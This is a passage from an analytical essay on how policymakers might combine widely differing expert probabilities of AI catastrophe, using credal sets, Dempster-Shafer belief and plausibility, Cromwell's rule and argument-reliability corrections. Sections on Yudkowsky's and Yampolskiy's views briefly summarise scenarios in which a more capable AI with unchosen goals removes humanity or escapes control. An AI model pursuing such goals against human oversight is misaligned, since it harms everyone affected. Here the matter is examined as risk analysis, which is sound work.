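The approach at least forces the analyst to state how much credence she gives to each prior. But the verdict can depend on small weights that nobody knows how to set. A weight of just over 1% on Yudkowsky's 95% prior alone brings the average above the action threshold, while the 3% prior would need more than a third of the weight to do the same. The analyst can therefore reach a verdict for refraining only if she is almost 99% sure that Yudkowsky's figure is wrong, and no evidence shows whether his prior should get a weight of 0.5% or 2%.

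She could respond by putting a distribution over the weights too. If she thinks 0.5% and 2% are equally good weights for Yudkowsky's prior, it gets 1.25%, which favours the restriction. But the verdict now depends on the even split, and she has no better evidence for that than for either weight.

Spreading the distribution more widely doesn't help either. One analyst might be sure that the right prior is close to 2%, while another gives 98% weight to a probability of zero and 2% weight to certain catastrophe. Both average 2%, so they calculate the same expected costs for the restriction. The difference would matter if the event could happen repeatedly, because the second analyst would learn far more from the first occurrence, but nobody can learn that way from extinction.

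Defenders of a single number can fairly answer that refusing to choose weights is arbitrary too. Frontier AI stays unrestricted while a government deliberates, and on the stipulated costs that is the better policy only if the danger is below 1%. They can also point out that a set's exact bounds are hard to justify to the last decimal place. The philosopher Jon Williamson similarly argues that a single probability is the right place to get off what he calls the "uncertainty escalator".

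Bradley's article gives the practical reply that an analyst should make her model of uncertainty only as complicated as the problem requires, just as someone who predicts tides must include the moon but can leave out Venus. If she uses a set for the restriction on frontier AI, she has to judge whether any reasonable prior lies on each side of 1%, but she doesn't have to say how credible each prior is, as she would with a distribution.

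### Do the estimates contain any information?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would reject both the pooled figure and the set. They argue that a government needs to justify costly policies to its citizens, and that a forecast can provide this justification only if it is backed by past cases, a reliable theory or the forecaster's own record. They think none of these is available for extinction caused by AI.

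An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which is good enough for insurance. People have tried to use animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps estimate how likely companies are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

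A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests. AI researchers have no comparable theory. Some have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

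A forecaster could have an excellent record and still exaggerate tiny risks ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they predict, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this affects only one of her forecasts in a hundred and barely changes her average score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score, two common measures of accuracy.

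These figures depend heavily on the mix of questions. Suppose a tournament asked only about unrelated events that each had a true probability of about one in a million. If a forecaster gave each event 1%, about 300 questions would be enough to show that her estimates were too high, because they would imply only a 5% chance that none of the events happened. The same test would take about 30,000 questions for a forecaster who never went below 0.01%, and even a forecaster who passed it might be wrong about AI.

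The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster unsure between several small probabilities has an incentive to report one of the larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this incentive, together with self-selection among forecasters and AI researchers, has inflated the published estimates. They acknowledge reasons why the estimates could instead be too low, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

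The blogger Scott Alexander has replied by defending the practice of giving probabilities to unique events in general. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him and say they object only to using these particular estimates in public policy. Another reply came from a reader who commented on their essay, asking whether uncertainty also weakens their own position. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, which is a surprisingly confident conclusion if nobody can estimate that risk.

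The reader's objection is strong. If the estimates contained no information, every probability from 0 to 1 would be admissible, and an analyst would have no more reason to refrain than to restrict. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. This resembles the unanimity rule with a lower bound close to zero for every decision. The restriction on frontier AI fails this test because it causes a loss of 1 if there is no danger, just as fire insurance would fail because the homeowner loses the premium if there is no fire.

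Their appeal to the burden of proof is more persuasive. If citizens can reasonably reject every estimate that favours a restriction, a government may owe it to them not to impose the restriction whenever the analysis is inconclusive. But this principle concerns how to act on an inconclusive result and doesn't affect which priors are reasonable.

### Asking separately about the evidence for and against

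Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also thinks a single probability is a poor way to express what people know about AI catastrophe. He proposes asking forecasters for more information. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses the example of a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. Nobody has seen the other three sides.

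At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief in a star. At most four sides could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who assumes the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a star a probability of 1/3. Each figure is the correct answer to a different question, and Lohn thinks people who state a P(doom) may be answering any of the three.

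For AI, he would divide an expert's opinion into certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I), which together add up to 1. Then

Belief = C, and Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I.

In Lohn's worked example, two invented experts are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. Their combined opinion depends on what the other 85% and 80% mean. If all of it is ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32% and the Plausibility is 100%.

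If each expert assigns the remainder to safety, their opinions partly conflict. Multiplying them gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on safety. The other 0.29 is conflict, with one expert's weight on catastrophe and the other's on safety. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03 ÷ 0.71 = 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. Lohn also tries a mixture in which the analyst considers each expert 30% reliable and treats the other 70% as ignorance.

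| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Confidence in safety | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Confidence in safety | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Confidence in safety, with experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Confidence in safety, with experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

All of these Beliefs are above 1%, but when the estimates are lower, the verdict can depend on how the remainder is interpreted. Dempster's rule combines the tournament medians of 0.38% and 3% into a Belief of 3.4% if the remainders represent ignorance. If they represent confidence in safety, Belief and Plausibility are both 0.012%, far below either median. An analyst using the action threshold would restrict frontier AI under the first interpretation but not under the second.

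The 0.012% is so low because Dempster's rule multiplies the experts' odds when there is no ignorance, so any estimate below 50% counts as evidence of safety. For the two forecasters who each moved from 1% to 3% on independent evidence, the rule gives about 0.1% instead of the correct 8.7%, because it leaves out their 1% starting point.

Lohn recommends both rules only for independent experts. For experts who have studied the same material, he suggests logarithmic pooling, which combines the parts of their opinions by weighted geometric means. With equal weights and no ignorance, the result is the geometric mean of the odds. For the two medians, this gives 1.07%, which is barely above the threshold. A single extreme estimate can change the result just as easily as before.

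Lohn, citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl, warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always legitimate lower and upper bounds for a credal set once an analyst has combined evidence from several sources. In his own example, if the remainders are ignorance, the first expert's range is 15–100% and the second's is 20–100%. A probability of 25% is compatible with both, yet the combined range of 32–100% excludes it. The 32% is the chance that at least one of two independent sources has established that catastrophe will happen. The lowest probability compatible with both experts' ranges is 20%.

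Lohn's approach could still help people find out what they disagree about. He shows that a group at 25% and a group at 0.1% might both have a Belief of only 0.05%. They would then agree about the strength of the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case for safety and how much remains unknown. A survey would need only two extra questions to reveal this, one about the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and one about the strength of the evidence against it. Lohn concedes that forecasters may answer these less accurately than questions about probability, which they have practised more.

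Nobody can work out a forecaster's certainties, or the Plausibility of catastrophe, from a published probability. Lohn's conversion sets the probability equal to C ÷ (C + N), where C is certainty of catastrophe and N is certainty of safety. A forecaster at 25% might be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety, which makes the Plausibility of catastrophe 25%. She might instead be 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of safety and otherwise ignorant, which makes it 99.7%.

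## Whether estimates near zero or near certainty belong

LeCun's 0.01% and Yudkowsky's 95% fix the ends of the hull, and similar figures can reverse a pooled estimate, so anyone setting the bounds has to decide how to treat them. Some analysts would exclude such estimates as overconfident, while others think that excluding them amounts to choosing the answer in advance. The case against a probability of exactly zero or one is the simplest because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about AI.

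### Exactly zero and exactly one

Evidence can't change an estimate of zero, or an estimate of one, which gives safety a probability of zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised people to reserve these values for statements that are logically false or logically true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a letter of 1650 in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". In Lindley's example, someone who gives the theory that the moon is made of green cheese even one chance in a million can change her mind when astronauts bring back samples of cheese, which she couldn't do if she had given it no chance.

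An AI catastrophe is logically possible, so the rule excludes Andreessen's 0% and the seven zeros from the 2022 tournament. A forecaster who rounded down to zero can still be included if she supplies the small probability she had in mind. A forecaster who meant exactly zero is claiming that no evidence could change her mind, even seeing an AI system seize power.

The fact that technology has never wiped out humanity doesn't justify an estimate of zero, though *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues from it that any estimate of the threat "ought to start from zero". If something has not happened in *n* trials, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that it will happen on the next trial as 1/(*n* + 2). If fifty earlier technologies are fair comparisons for AI, the rule gives 1 in 52, or about 1.9%, and it would take almost 10,000 safe technologies to bring the estimate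 down to 0.01%. The rule assumes that every underlying rate was equally plausible at the start, which many people would dispute, but it shows that a short record is weak evidence for an estimate near zero.

### Belief inertia

Removing 0 and 1 from the set achieves little if it still contains every number between them. Suppose researchers find evidence that is a million times as probable if AI is dangerous as if it is not. A prior of one in a hundred million rises to about 1%, but a prior of one in a hundred trillion rises only to one in a hundred million. However small a posterior we name, some prior in the set leads to it. The bounds therefore stay at 0 and 1, which is the most severe form of belief inertia. In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) credit Peter Walley with the general result that a completely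 uninformative set stays uninformative, whatever the type or amount of data.

Walley's solution was a "near-ignorance" set of priors, which leaves the probability of the next outcome unrestricted but limits the priors for the underlying frequency. In one version, each prior has the weight of a few imaginary tosses, say two, divided in any proportion between heads and tails. Before any real tosses, the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, it lies between 500/1,002 and 502/1,002, or about 49.9% and 50.1%.

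Piatti and colleagues prove that this escape fails when the observations can be wrong. In their example, doctors test a population for a disease, and the test has known rates of false positives and false negatives. Some priors in the set make it almost certain that nobody is ill, so the positive results are probably all mistakes. Others make it almost certain that everybody is ill. However many people the doctors test, and however rarely the test errs, the probability that the next person is ill still runs from 0 to 1. Safety tests of AI also make mistakes, so an analyst who used such a set to estimate how many AI systems are deceptive would learn nothing about whether the next one is.

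The near-certain priors cause the problem, but an analyst who drops them is no longer near-ignorant. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder turns this into a dilemma for philosophers such as James Joyce, who want the set to contain every probability compatible with the evidence. When evidence is scarce, that includes almost every probability. Joyce accepts that someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias can't learn from tossing it. Vallinder argues that Joyce's view has the same result for every claim that a person's evidence neither proves nor refutes, which is hard to accept. But narrowing the set means going beyond the evidence, which is what Joyce criticised single probabilities for doing.

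Vallinder also shows that excluding probabilities near 0% and 100% isn't always enough. Suppose the analyst admits only priors that put the chance of heads on the first toss between 1% and 99%. One of these priors has the weight of 100,000 earlier tosses with 1,520 heads, so it starts at about 1.5%. After 500 heads in 1,000 real tosses, it has risen only to 2%. For any value between 1% and 99%, the set contains a prior with enough weight to end up at that value after the same tosses.

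For a single yes-or-no hypothesis, each prior is one number. If everyone accepts the same likelihood ratio, the evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor whether the lower bound is 0.01% or 3%. An analyst who instead estimates a failure rate from repeated trials must also limit how strongly each prior resists change from new data.

Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, tries to avoid inertia by constraining the set as a whole, which fits Pericchi's collective reading. Vallinder would either admit that the choice of the first set is largely subjective or add more structure, such as weights on the priors. None of these proposals identifies the right lower bound for AI catastrophe.

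### How much evidence an extreme estimate needs

Even if evidence can move a bound, the bound may be too far from the threshold for any realistic evidence to move it across. The table below shows how strong the evidence must be to bring various estimates to the 1% action threshold. The last column uses the invented safety test from earlier, in which a bad result is five times as probable if AI is dangerous and a clean result is 1.8 times as probable if it is not.

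| Estimate | Evidence needed to reach 1% | Independent test results in a row |
|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred million | 1,010,000 to 1 for danger | 9 bad |
| 0.00002% (Thorstad) | 50,500 to 1 for danger | 7 bad |
| 0.01% (usual reading of LeCun) | 101 to 1 for danger | 3 bad |
| 95% (Yudkowsky) | 1,880 to 1 for safety | 13 clean |
| 99.9% (Yampolskiy's lower figure) | 98,900 to 1 for safety | 20 clean |
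| 99.999999% (Yampolskiy's higher figure) | 9.9 billion to 1 for safety | 40 clean |

Nine bad results count in full only if they are independent. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the test has a flaw that would produce all nine, the results can be at most about a thousand times as probable if the AI is dangerous as if it is safe. An analyst who includes an estimate of one in a hundred million in the set therefore rules out, in practice, any case where all the priors favor the restriction on frontier AI.

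That is a reason for her to check the estimate carefully, but not to reject it. If the danger really is that small, she should need strong evidence to believe otherwise.

### The reliability of the reasoning

A better objection concerns the reasoning that produced the number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

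P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an expert argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her argument fails, and that if it does, the probability of catastrophe is 1%. The case where her argument holds contributes about one in a million to the total risk, and the case where it fails contributes ten in a million. The total is therefore about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that she has made a mistake.

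A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is a modest assumption for scientific work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny given to those in the leading journals. Retractions catch only some of the serious errors. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of statistical results. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4–8 megatons, but it reached 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one of the ingredients.

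Their main examples come from particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One calculation for a collider at Brookhaven put the risk from a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about thirty steps, so an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of failing. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this kind of argument. It relied on the Earth's long survival, but even if such disasters were common, anyone alive to observe their planet would see one that had survived. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year. Because a flawed argument can still reach the right reassuring conclusion, the formula must include P(X | not A) as well as P(not A).

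*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider as less than 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small reflects little more than his confidence in the physics. Mangano and a colleague gave a better defence in their written analysis, using three arguments that would all have to be wrong for the defence to fail. Black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge that would have revealed the danger in nature. If both claims are wrong, the survival of dense stars shows that any black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

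Ord and colleagues answer several objections. One is that doubt about an argument could lower the risk as easily as raise it. That is true of moderate estimates, but almost any other figure is higher than an estimate of one in a billion. Another is that their method would forbid people to drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so is harmless. They reply that not dropping it seems equally likely to destroy the world, so the two remote risks cancel out. They also consider doubt about their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the risk is one in a billion, a 10% chance that their corrected figure of one in a million is right still puts the overall risk at about one in ten million.

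Tiny probabilities can be justified. Yudkowsky has remarked that nobody could run a lottery without correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million. But a lottery's odds follow from a known mechanism, and no comparable mechanism is known for AI catastrophe.

The same calculation applies to claims of near certainty. Suppose an argument gives a 99.999999% probability of catastrophe, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk is 20% if it is. The overall probability of catastrophe is then about 96%. To keep the original figure, someone would have to believe there is at most a one in a hundred million chance that the argument is wrong and humanity survives.

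The correction applies similar reasoning to both ends, but it can change the policy decision only at the low end. Both 96% and 99.999999% favour the restriction. LeCun's 0.01%, however, rises above the threshold if there is a one-in-three chance that his reasoning fails and the risk is then 3%, or a one-in-ten chance that it fails and the risk is then 10%. Smaller doubts raise his figure without changing the decision, as in the example of 11 in a million.

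The analyst has to estimate the risk that remains if the argument fails, which is close to the question LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree about. She may also count the same doubt twice, since some forecasters, such as Hinton, have already adjusted their figures for other people's views. The formula is meant for the output of an argument, so before applying it to a published estimate, the analyst should check whether the forecaster has already allowed for error.

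### Why some people put the danger near zero

LeCun's main reason is technical. According to a critic's post, *Munk AI debate*, LeCun thinks he knows in broad outline how to build human-level AI that stays subservient to people. He has also called a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly more capable almost at once, "utterly impossible". If he is right about both, engineers can find and fix problems one at a time, as they did with earlier machines, and no single mistake will be fatal.

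That is a respectable argument for a low estimate, but it doesn't support one as low as 0.01%. The critic thinks LeCun's design would produce AI that pursues its own interests with callous disregard for humanity. Even if the design works, it protects people only from the systems that use it, and other companies may choose a different design. To justify 0.01%, LeCun would need to be at least 99% sure of his whole argument, even if the risk were only 1% should he be wrong.

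LeCun may not hold that figure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that he considers any estimate a wild guess but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone who gives nuclear holocaust a 1% chance could say the same while putting doom at 0.1%. A reader commenting on *Transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* asks whether LeCun has ever claimed that the risk is below 0.1%. The reader takes him to mean that the danger is very low today, that the problem looks manageable, and that people can reconsider if things look bleak, a position that depends on their noticing the trouble in time.

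Thorstad's doubts are about the kind of evidence offered for existential risk. The outline of a podcast interview with him, *Evidence, Uncertainty and Existential Risk*, lists several ways he thinks people overestimate existential risk, followed by the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He has also written a paper titled *Against the singularity hypothesis*. A reader commenting on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* describes people like him as "conservative" about the power of abstract arguments when there is little relevant data. On this account, they don't think such arguments tell us much, but they aren't afraid of extreme predictions.

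In Bayesian terms, that means giving the arguments a likelihood ratio close to one, which leaves a prior almost unchanged and so can't explain why it was tiny. Thorstad's defenders can add that the story of AI catastrophe has many parts, each needing separate support. If six things must all happen and each has an 8% chance given the ones before, the probability of all six is about 0.00003%, which is close to his figure.

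Such products are fragile, however, because the same mistake can affect several steps. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the sceptic has misjudged the whole subject, in which case each step really has a 60% chance. The chance of all six happening would then be 4.7%, so this possibility alone adds about 0.05% to the total probability. That is roughly 1,800 times the original product, but still below the action threshold.

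Some low figures may not express probabilities. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* points out that when philosophers dismiss AI risk, it is often unclear whether they think its probability is negligible or think people should ignore the risk even if it isn't. The analyst should include only the first kind of claim in a set of priors, because the second is a view about how to make decisions.

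### Why others put it near certainty

Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers can train an AI system to behave well but can't choose the goals it ends up with. If the system were far more capable than people, it would then have reasons to remove them as an obstacle. Researchers usually learn from failed attempts, but nobody would survive this one to try again.

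Yudkowsky thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, requires a long list of conditions. Suppose five things must go right and each has an even chance given the others. The probability of survival is then about 3%, so someone can reach 97% for catastrophe without being especially confident about any one condition. This calculation multiplies probabilities as Thorstad's does, but for survival instead of catastrophe, and it has the same weakness. If there is a one-in-five chance that Yudkowsky's outlook is mistaken, and each condition is 90% likely in that case, the probability of catastrophe falls to about 86%.

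Yampolskiy's case depends on time, because he argues that people would have to control a more intelligent system without a serious failure for as long as it exists. He says no software has ever met that standard. A constant 6.7% annual risk of catastrophe compounds to 99.9% over a century, and a constant 16.8% annual risk would produce the higher of his two figures over the same period. His estimates are therefore less outlandish than they look if the annual risk never falls.

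But if there is even a 5% chance that people find a lasting solution in time, or decide not to build such systems, his figure can't exceed 95%. His estimates also vary. Axios reports 99.99%, and among his other published figures, the highest implies odds about 100,000 times the lowest. These numbers reflect his conviction that control is impossible, and the exact number of nines adds little information.

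### Karnofsky's narrower claim

Karnofsky meant his limits of 10% and 90% only for the risk of an AI takeover, which need not kill everyone, in a future where transformative AI arrives soon. An analyst who nevertheless used them as the bounds of a reasonable set would exclude estimates near zero and near certainty, along with every survey median below 10%.

Someone could accept his lower limit and still give a very low unconditional estimate. If she puts the chance of transformative AI arriving that soon at 5%, and the chance of a takeover in that case at 10%, early arrival adds only 0.5 percentage points to her estimate. To get down to 0.01%, she would have to put the chance of early arrival at no more than 0.1% and consider the danger from later AI negligible.

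Karnofsky's doubt is therefore a problem for LeCun only if LeCun expects such systems soon. It bears more directly on Yudkowsky, whose argument seems to apply to any system of that kind, whenever developers build it. Still, it is one informed person's judgment about a question he called far from easy.

### Keep, trim, truncate or demand an argument

An analyst can respond to extreme estimates in four main ways. She can keep them, trim a fixed share of estimates from each end of the list, or truncate by raising every estimate below a floor to that floor and lowering any above a ceiling to that ceiling. She can also admit an extreme estimate only if its holder has an argument reliable enough to support it.

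| Remedy | Interval from the five values | Output | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 0.01–95% | Undecided | Every published estimate is reasonable |
| Trim one estimate from each end | 0.38–25% | Undecided | Unusual estimates are wrong, equally often at both ends |
| Truncate at 0.3% and 90.3% | 0.3–90.3% | Undecided | No argument about AI is more than 90% reliable |
| Demand an argument of matching reliability | 0.38–25% | Undecided | Someone can judge the arguments fairly |

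Keeping every estimate avoids having to judge anyone, but the analyst must at least apply Cromwell's rule and leave out the zeros.

Trimming is easy to do and hard to manipulate with a single estimate. But it works by counting people, so the result depends on who published. If sceptics tend not to give figures, the lowest published estimates are not the lowest that people hold, and removing them makes the bias worse. Trimming may also leave extreme estimates in, as in the tournament forecasts, where an estimate of one in a million remained.

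Removing a share of the *estimates* gives the same result in probabilities and in odds, because the forecasters rank in the same order on both scales. When a share of the *range* is removed, the result depends on the scale. Cutting 5% of the length of the five-value hull from each end, measured in percentage points, leaves 4.8–90.3%, and the restriction is favoured under every prior in that range. This cut multiplies the odds at the lower bound by 500 but only halves the odds at the upper bound. If the analyst measures the range in log odds instead, the same cut changes the odds at both bounds by a factor of 1.8 and leaves 0.018–91.2%, which does not settle whether the restriction is favoured.

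Measuring distance in percentage points can also favour low estimates. Suppose the analyst repeatedly drops the estimate farthest from the average. She drops 95% first whether she uses percentage points or log odds. She then drops 25% if she uses percentage points, leaving 0.01–3%, or 0.01% if she uses log odds, leaving 0.38–25%. She should use log odds for either method if she wants the same ratio between odds to count equally at both ends.

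Truncation keeps sceptical and alarmed forecasters in the set but limits how far they can move its bounds. The limits in the table come from Ord and colleagues' formula. If any argument has a one-in-ten chance of failing, and the risk is 3% when it fails, a claim of zero becomes 0.3% and a claim of certainty becomes 90.3%. The analyst can defend these limits, but they depend on the two inputs she chooses. If she put the risk after failure at 10%, the floor would be 1%, which would rule out a verdict for refraining however low the published estimates were.

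Requiring people to argue for their estimates is the only remedy that distinguishes between two people who give the same number. The arguments shouldn't have to be statistical. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without any large trials to support them. It argues that rough expert probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the choices. It also considers the worry that people could block anything by alleging a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, and answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. That answer helps justify taking the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that a low estimate is unreasonable.

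The same formula shows how reliable an argument has to be. The following table assumes a 3% risk when the argument fails and gives the largest chance of failure each estimate allows, even if a sound argument would establish complete safety or certain doom.

| Estimate | Largest chance that the argument fails |
|---|---|
| 0.00002% | 1 in 150,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 300 |
| 0.38% | 1 in 8 |
| 95% | 1 in 19 |
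| 99.9% | 1 in 970 |
| 99.999999% | 1 in 97 million |

On these figures, an estimate of 0.01% requires a far more reliable argument than an estimate of 95% does. This comparison depends on putting the risk at 3% before considering any argument. Someone who put it at one in a million would need much less to defend a low estimate, but would first have to explain how they know the risk is that low.

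The 0.01% estimate requires an untested design for subservient AI to be reliable 299 times in 300, and the 95% estimate requires a forecast of how an unbuilt system will behave to be reliable 18 times in 19. Both are unlikely, so an analyst who thinks that arguments about AI go wrong at least one time in ten should exclude both estimates. The superforecasters' 0.38% can stay, and it is enough to keep the lower bound below 1%.

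## How the width of the set determines how often there is no verdict

The range spanned by the five illustrative values and the trimmed set of 0.38–25% both extend from below the 1% action threshold to above it, so neither gives a verdict on the restriction on frontier AI before any evidence arrives. Enough evidence will move every prior in a set to the same side of the threshold. A wider set needs more evidence, so an analyst who uses one will more often still be undecided after a safety test.

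### The band of inconclusive evidence

Let *T* be the odds at the action threshold, here 1 to 99. Let *l* and *u* be the prior odds at the lower and upper bounds, and let *R* be the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which everyone is assumed to accept. Updating moves the bounds to *lR* and *uR*. Every prior favours acting if *lR* is above *T*, and every prior favours refraining if *uR* is below *T*. The unanimity rule therefore gives no verdict when

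*T*/*u* < *R* < *T*/*l*.

The ratio of the top of this band to the bottom is *u*/*l*, the width of the set. The threshold cancels out, so a change in the stakes moves the band but doesn't change this ratio.

For the set of 0.38–25%, the odds of danger at the bounds are 1 to 262 and 1 to 3. The band of likelihood ratios that give no verdict runs from 3/99, or 1/33, to 262/99, or about 2.6. If a test result is more than about 2.6 times as probable with danger as without it, every prior in the set supports the restriction. If it is more than 33 times as probable without danger as with it, every prior supports refraining.

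Each bound sets one end of the band. Admitting LeCun's 0.01% lowers the lower bound, so more alarming evidence is needed before everyone agrees to act. Admitting Yudkowsky's 95% raises the upper bound, so more reassuring evidence is needed before everyone agrees to refrain.

### From the band to frequencies

To turn the band into frequencies, the analyst needs to know how often evidence of each strength occurs. Suppose a safety test produces a score that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 if there is no danger and on 2 if there is. The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio then also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of +2 if the danger is real and −2 if it is not. A typical result shifts the odds by a factor of about 7.4 in the right direction, but about one result in six shifts them in the wrong direction. Nobody has a test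 of AI danger with known properties like these, so the resulting frequencies illustrate the effect of width and are not forecasts.

On the logarithmic scale, the band for 0.38–25% runs from −3.50 to 0.97. If the danger is real, those ends lie 2.75 and 0.51 standard deviations below the mean. About 0.3% of results fall below the lower end and 30.4% below the upper end, so 30% fall inside the band. If there is no danger, the lower end lies 0.75 standard deviations below the mean and the upper end 1.49 above it, so 70% of results fall inside. The same calculation gives the following shares for four sets from earlier sections.

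| Set | Likelihood ratios that give no verdict | Undecided if the danger is real | Undecided if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull of the five values, 0.01–95% | 1/1,880 to 101 | 90% | 99.7% |
| One value trimmed from each end, 0.38–25% | 1/33 to 2.6 | 30% | 70% |
| Contamination around 3% with ε = 0.1, 2.7–12.7% | 1/14 to 1/2.7 | 6% | 32% |
| Odds factor of 10 around 3%, 0.31–23.6% | 1/31 to 3.3 | 34% | 71% |

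An analyst who uses the full hull would almost never get a verdict from this test. She would also learn little from knowing only that the analysis was undecided, because that result is almost as common when the danger is real as when it is not. It should lower her odds of danger by only about 9%.

The no-danger column is higher in every row because the 1% threshold is low. All four sets extend much further above it than below it in odds, so it takes stronger evidence to persuade everyone to refrain. For the 0.38–25% set, someone at the lower bound should also expect the test to leave the group undecided 70% of the time, and someone at the upper bound should expect 60%.

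The effect of a single extreme estimate falls mostly on one column.

| Set | Undecided if the danger is real | Undecided if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38–25% | 30% | 70% |
| With 0.01% added | 90% | 77% |
| With 95% added | 30% | 93% |
| With both added | 90% | 99.7% |

Including the sceptical estimate in the set triples the share of real dangers that produce no verdict. Including the alarmed estimate hardly affects those cases, but it makes a verdict for refraining rare when there is no danger. Someone who mainly worries about missing a real danger should therefore examine the lowest estimate most carefully, and someone more worried about needless restriction should focus on the highest.

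The contamination set does well partly because it is narrow, with a width of about 5, and partly because all of it is above 1% before the test. The analyst therefore starts with a verdict for acting, which only reassuring results can change. The same ε around a base of 0.38% gives a set of 0.34–10.3%, which gives no verdict in 31% of cases if the danger is real and 52% if it is not.

Width does put a ceiling on indecision wherever the set sits. The worst position for a band is centred on the average result, and the share of results inside it is then

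2Φ(ln *W* ÷ 2*s*) − 1,

where *W* is the width, *s* is the standard deviation of the log likelihood ratio, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. A set of 0.5–5%, with a width of 10.5, can be undecided in at most 44% of cases of either kind. To guarantee less than 10%, the width would have to be below about 1.65, which is roughly the gap between 3% and 4.9%. Even the two tournament medians, with a width of about 8, are much further apart than that.

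### Stronger evidence and other thresholds

The next table changes one input at a time. Each cell gives the share undecided if the danger is real, then the share undecided if it is not. The first two columns of results still use the 1% threshold, and the last two use the original test.

| Set | Weaker test, *s* = 1 | Stronger test, *s* = 4 | Threshold of 0.1% | Threshold of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
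| 0.01–95% | Almost 100%, almost 100% | 20%, 45% | 56%, 98% | 99%, 94% |
| 0.38–25% | 68%, 93% | 4%, 12% | 5%, 60% | 69%, 32% |
| 2.7–12.7% | 6%, 29% | 1%, 5% | 0.4%, 19% | 25%, 15% |
| 0.31–23.6% | 75%, 95% | 4%, 12% | 6%, 64% | 72%, 31% |

The mean of the log likelihood ratio changes with its standard deviation, *s*, because for a bell curve of this kind the mean is half the square of *s*. It is ±0.5 for the weaker test and ±8 for the stronger one. The stronger test is equivalent to four independent runs of the original.

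Four runs are enough to make the trimmed set decisive in most cases, although they don't change its width. For the hull, getting the undecided share below 10% would take six independent runs if the danger is real and eight if it is not. If the runs share a flaw, even eight may not be enough.

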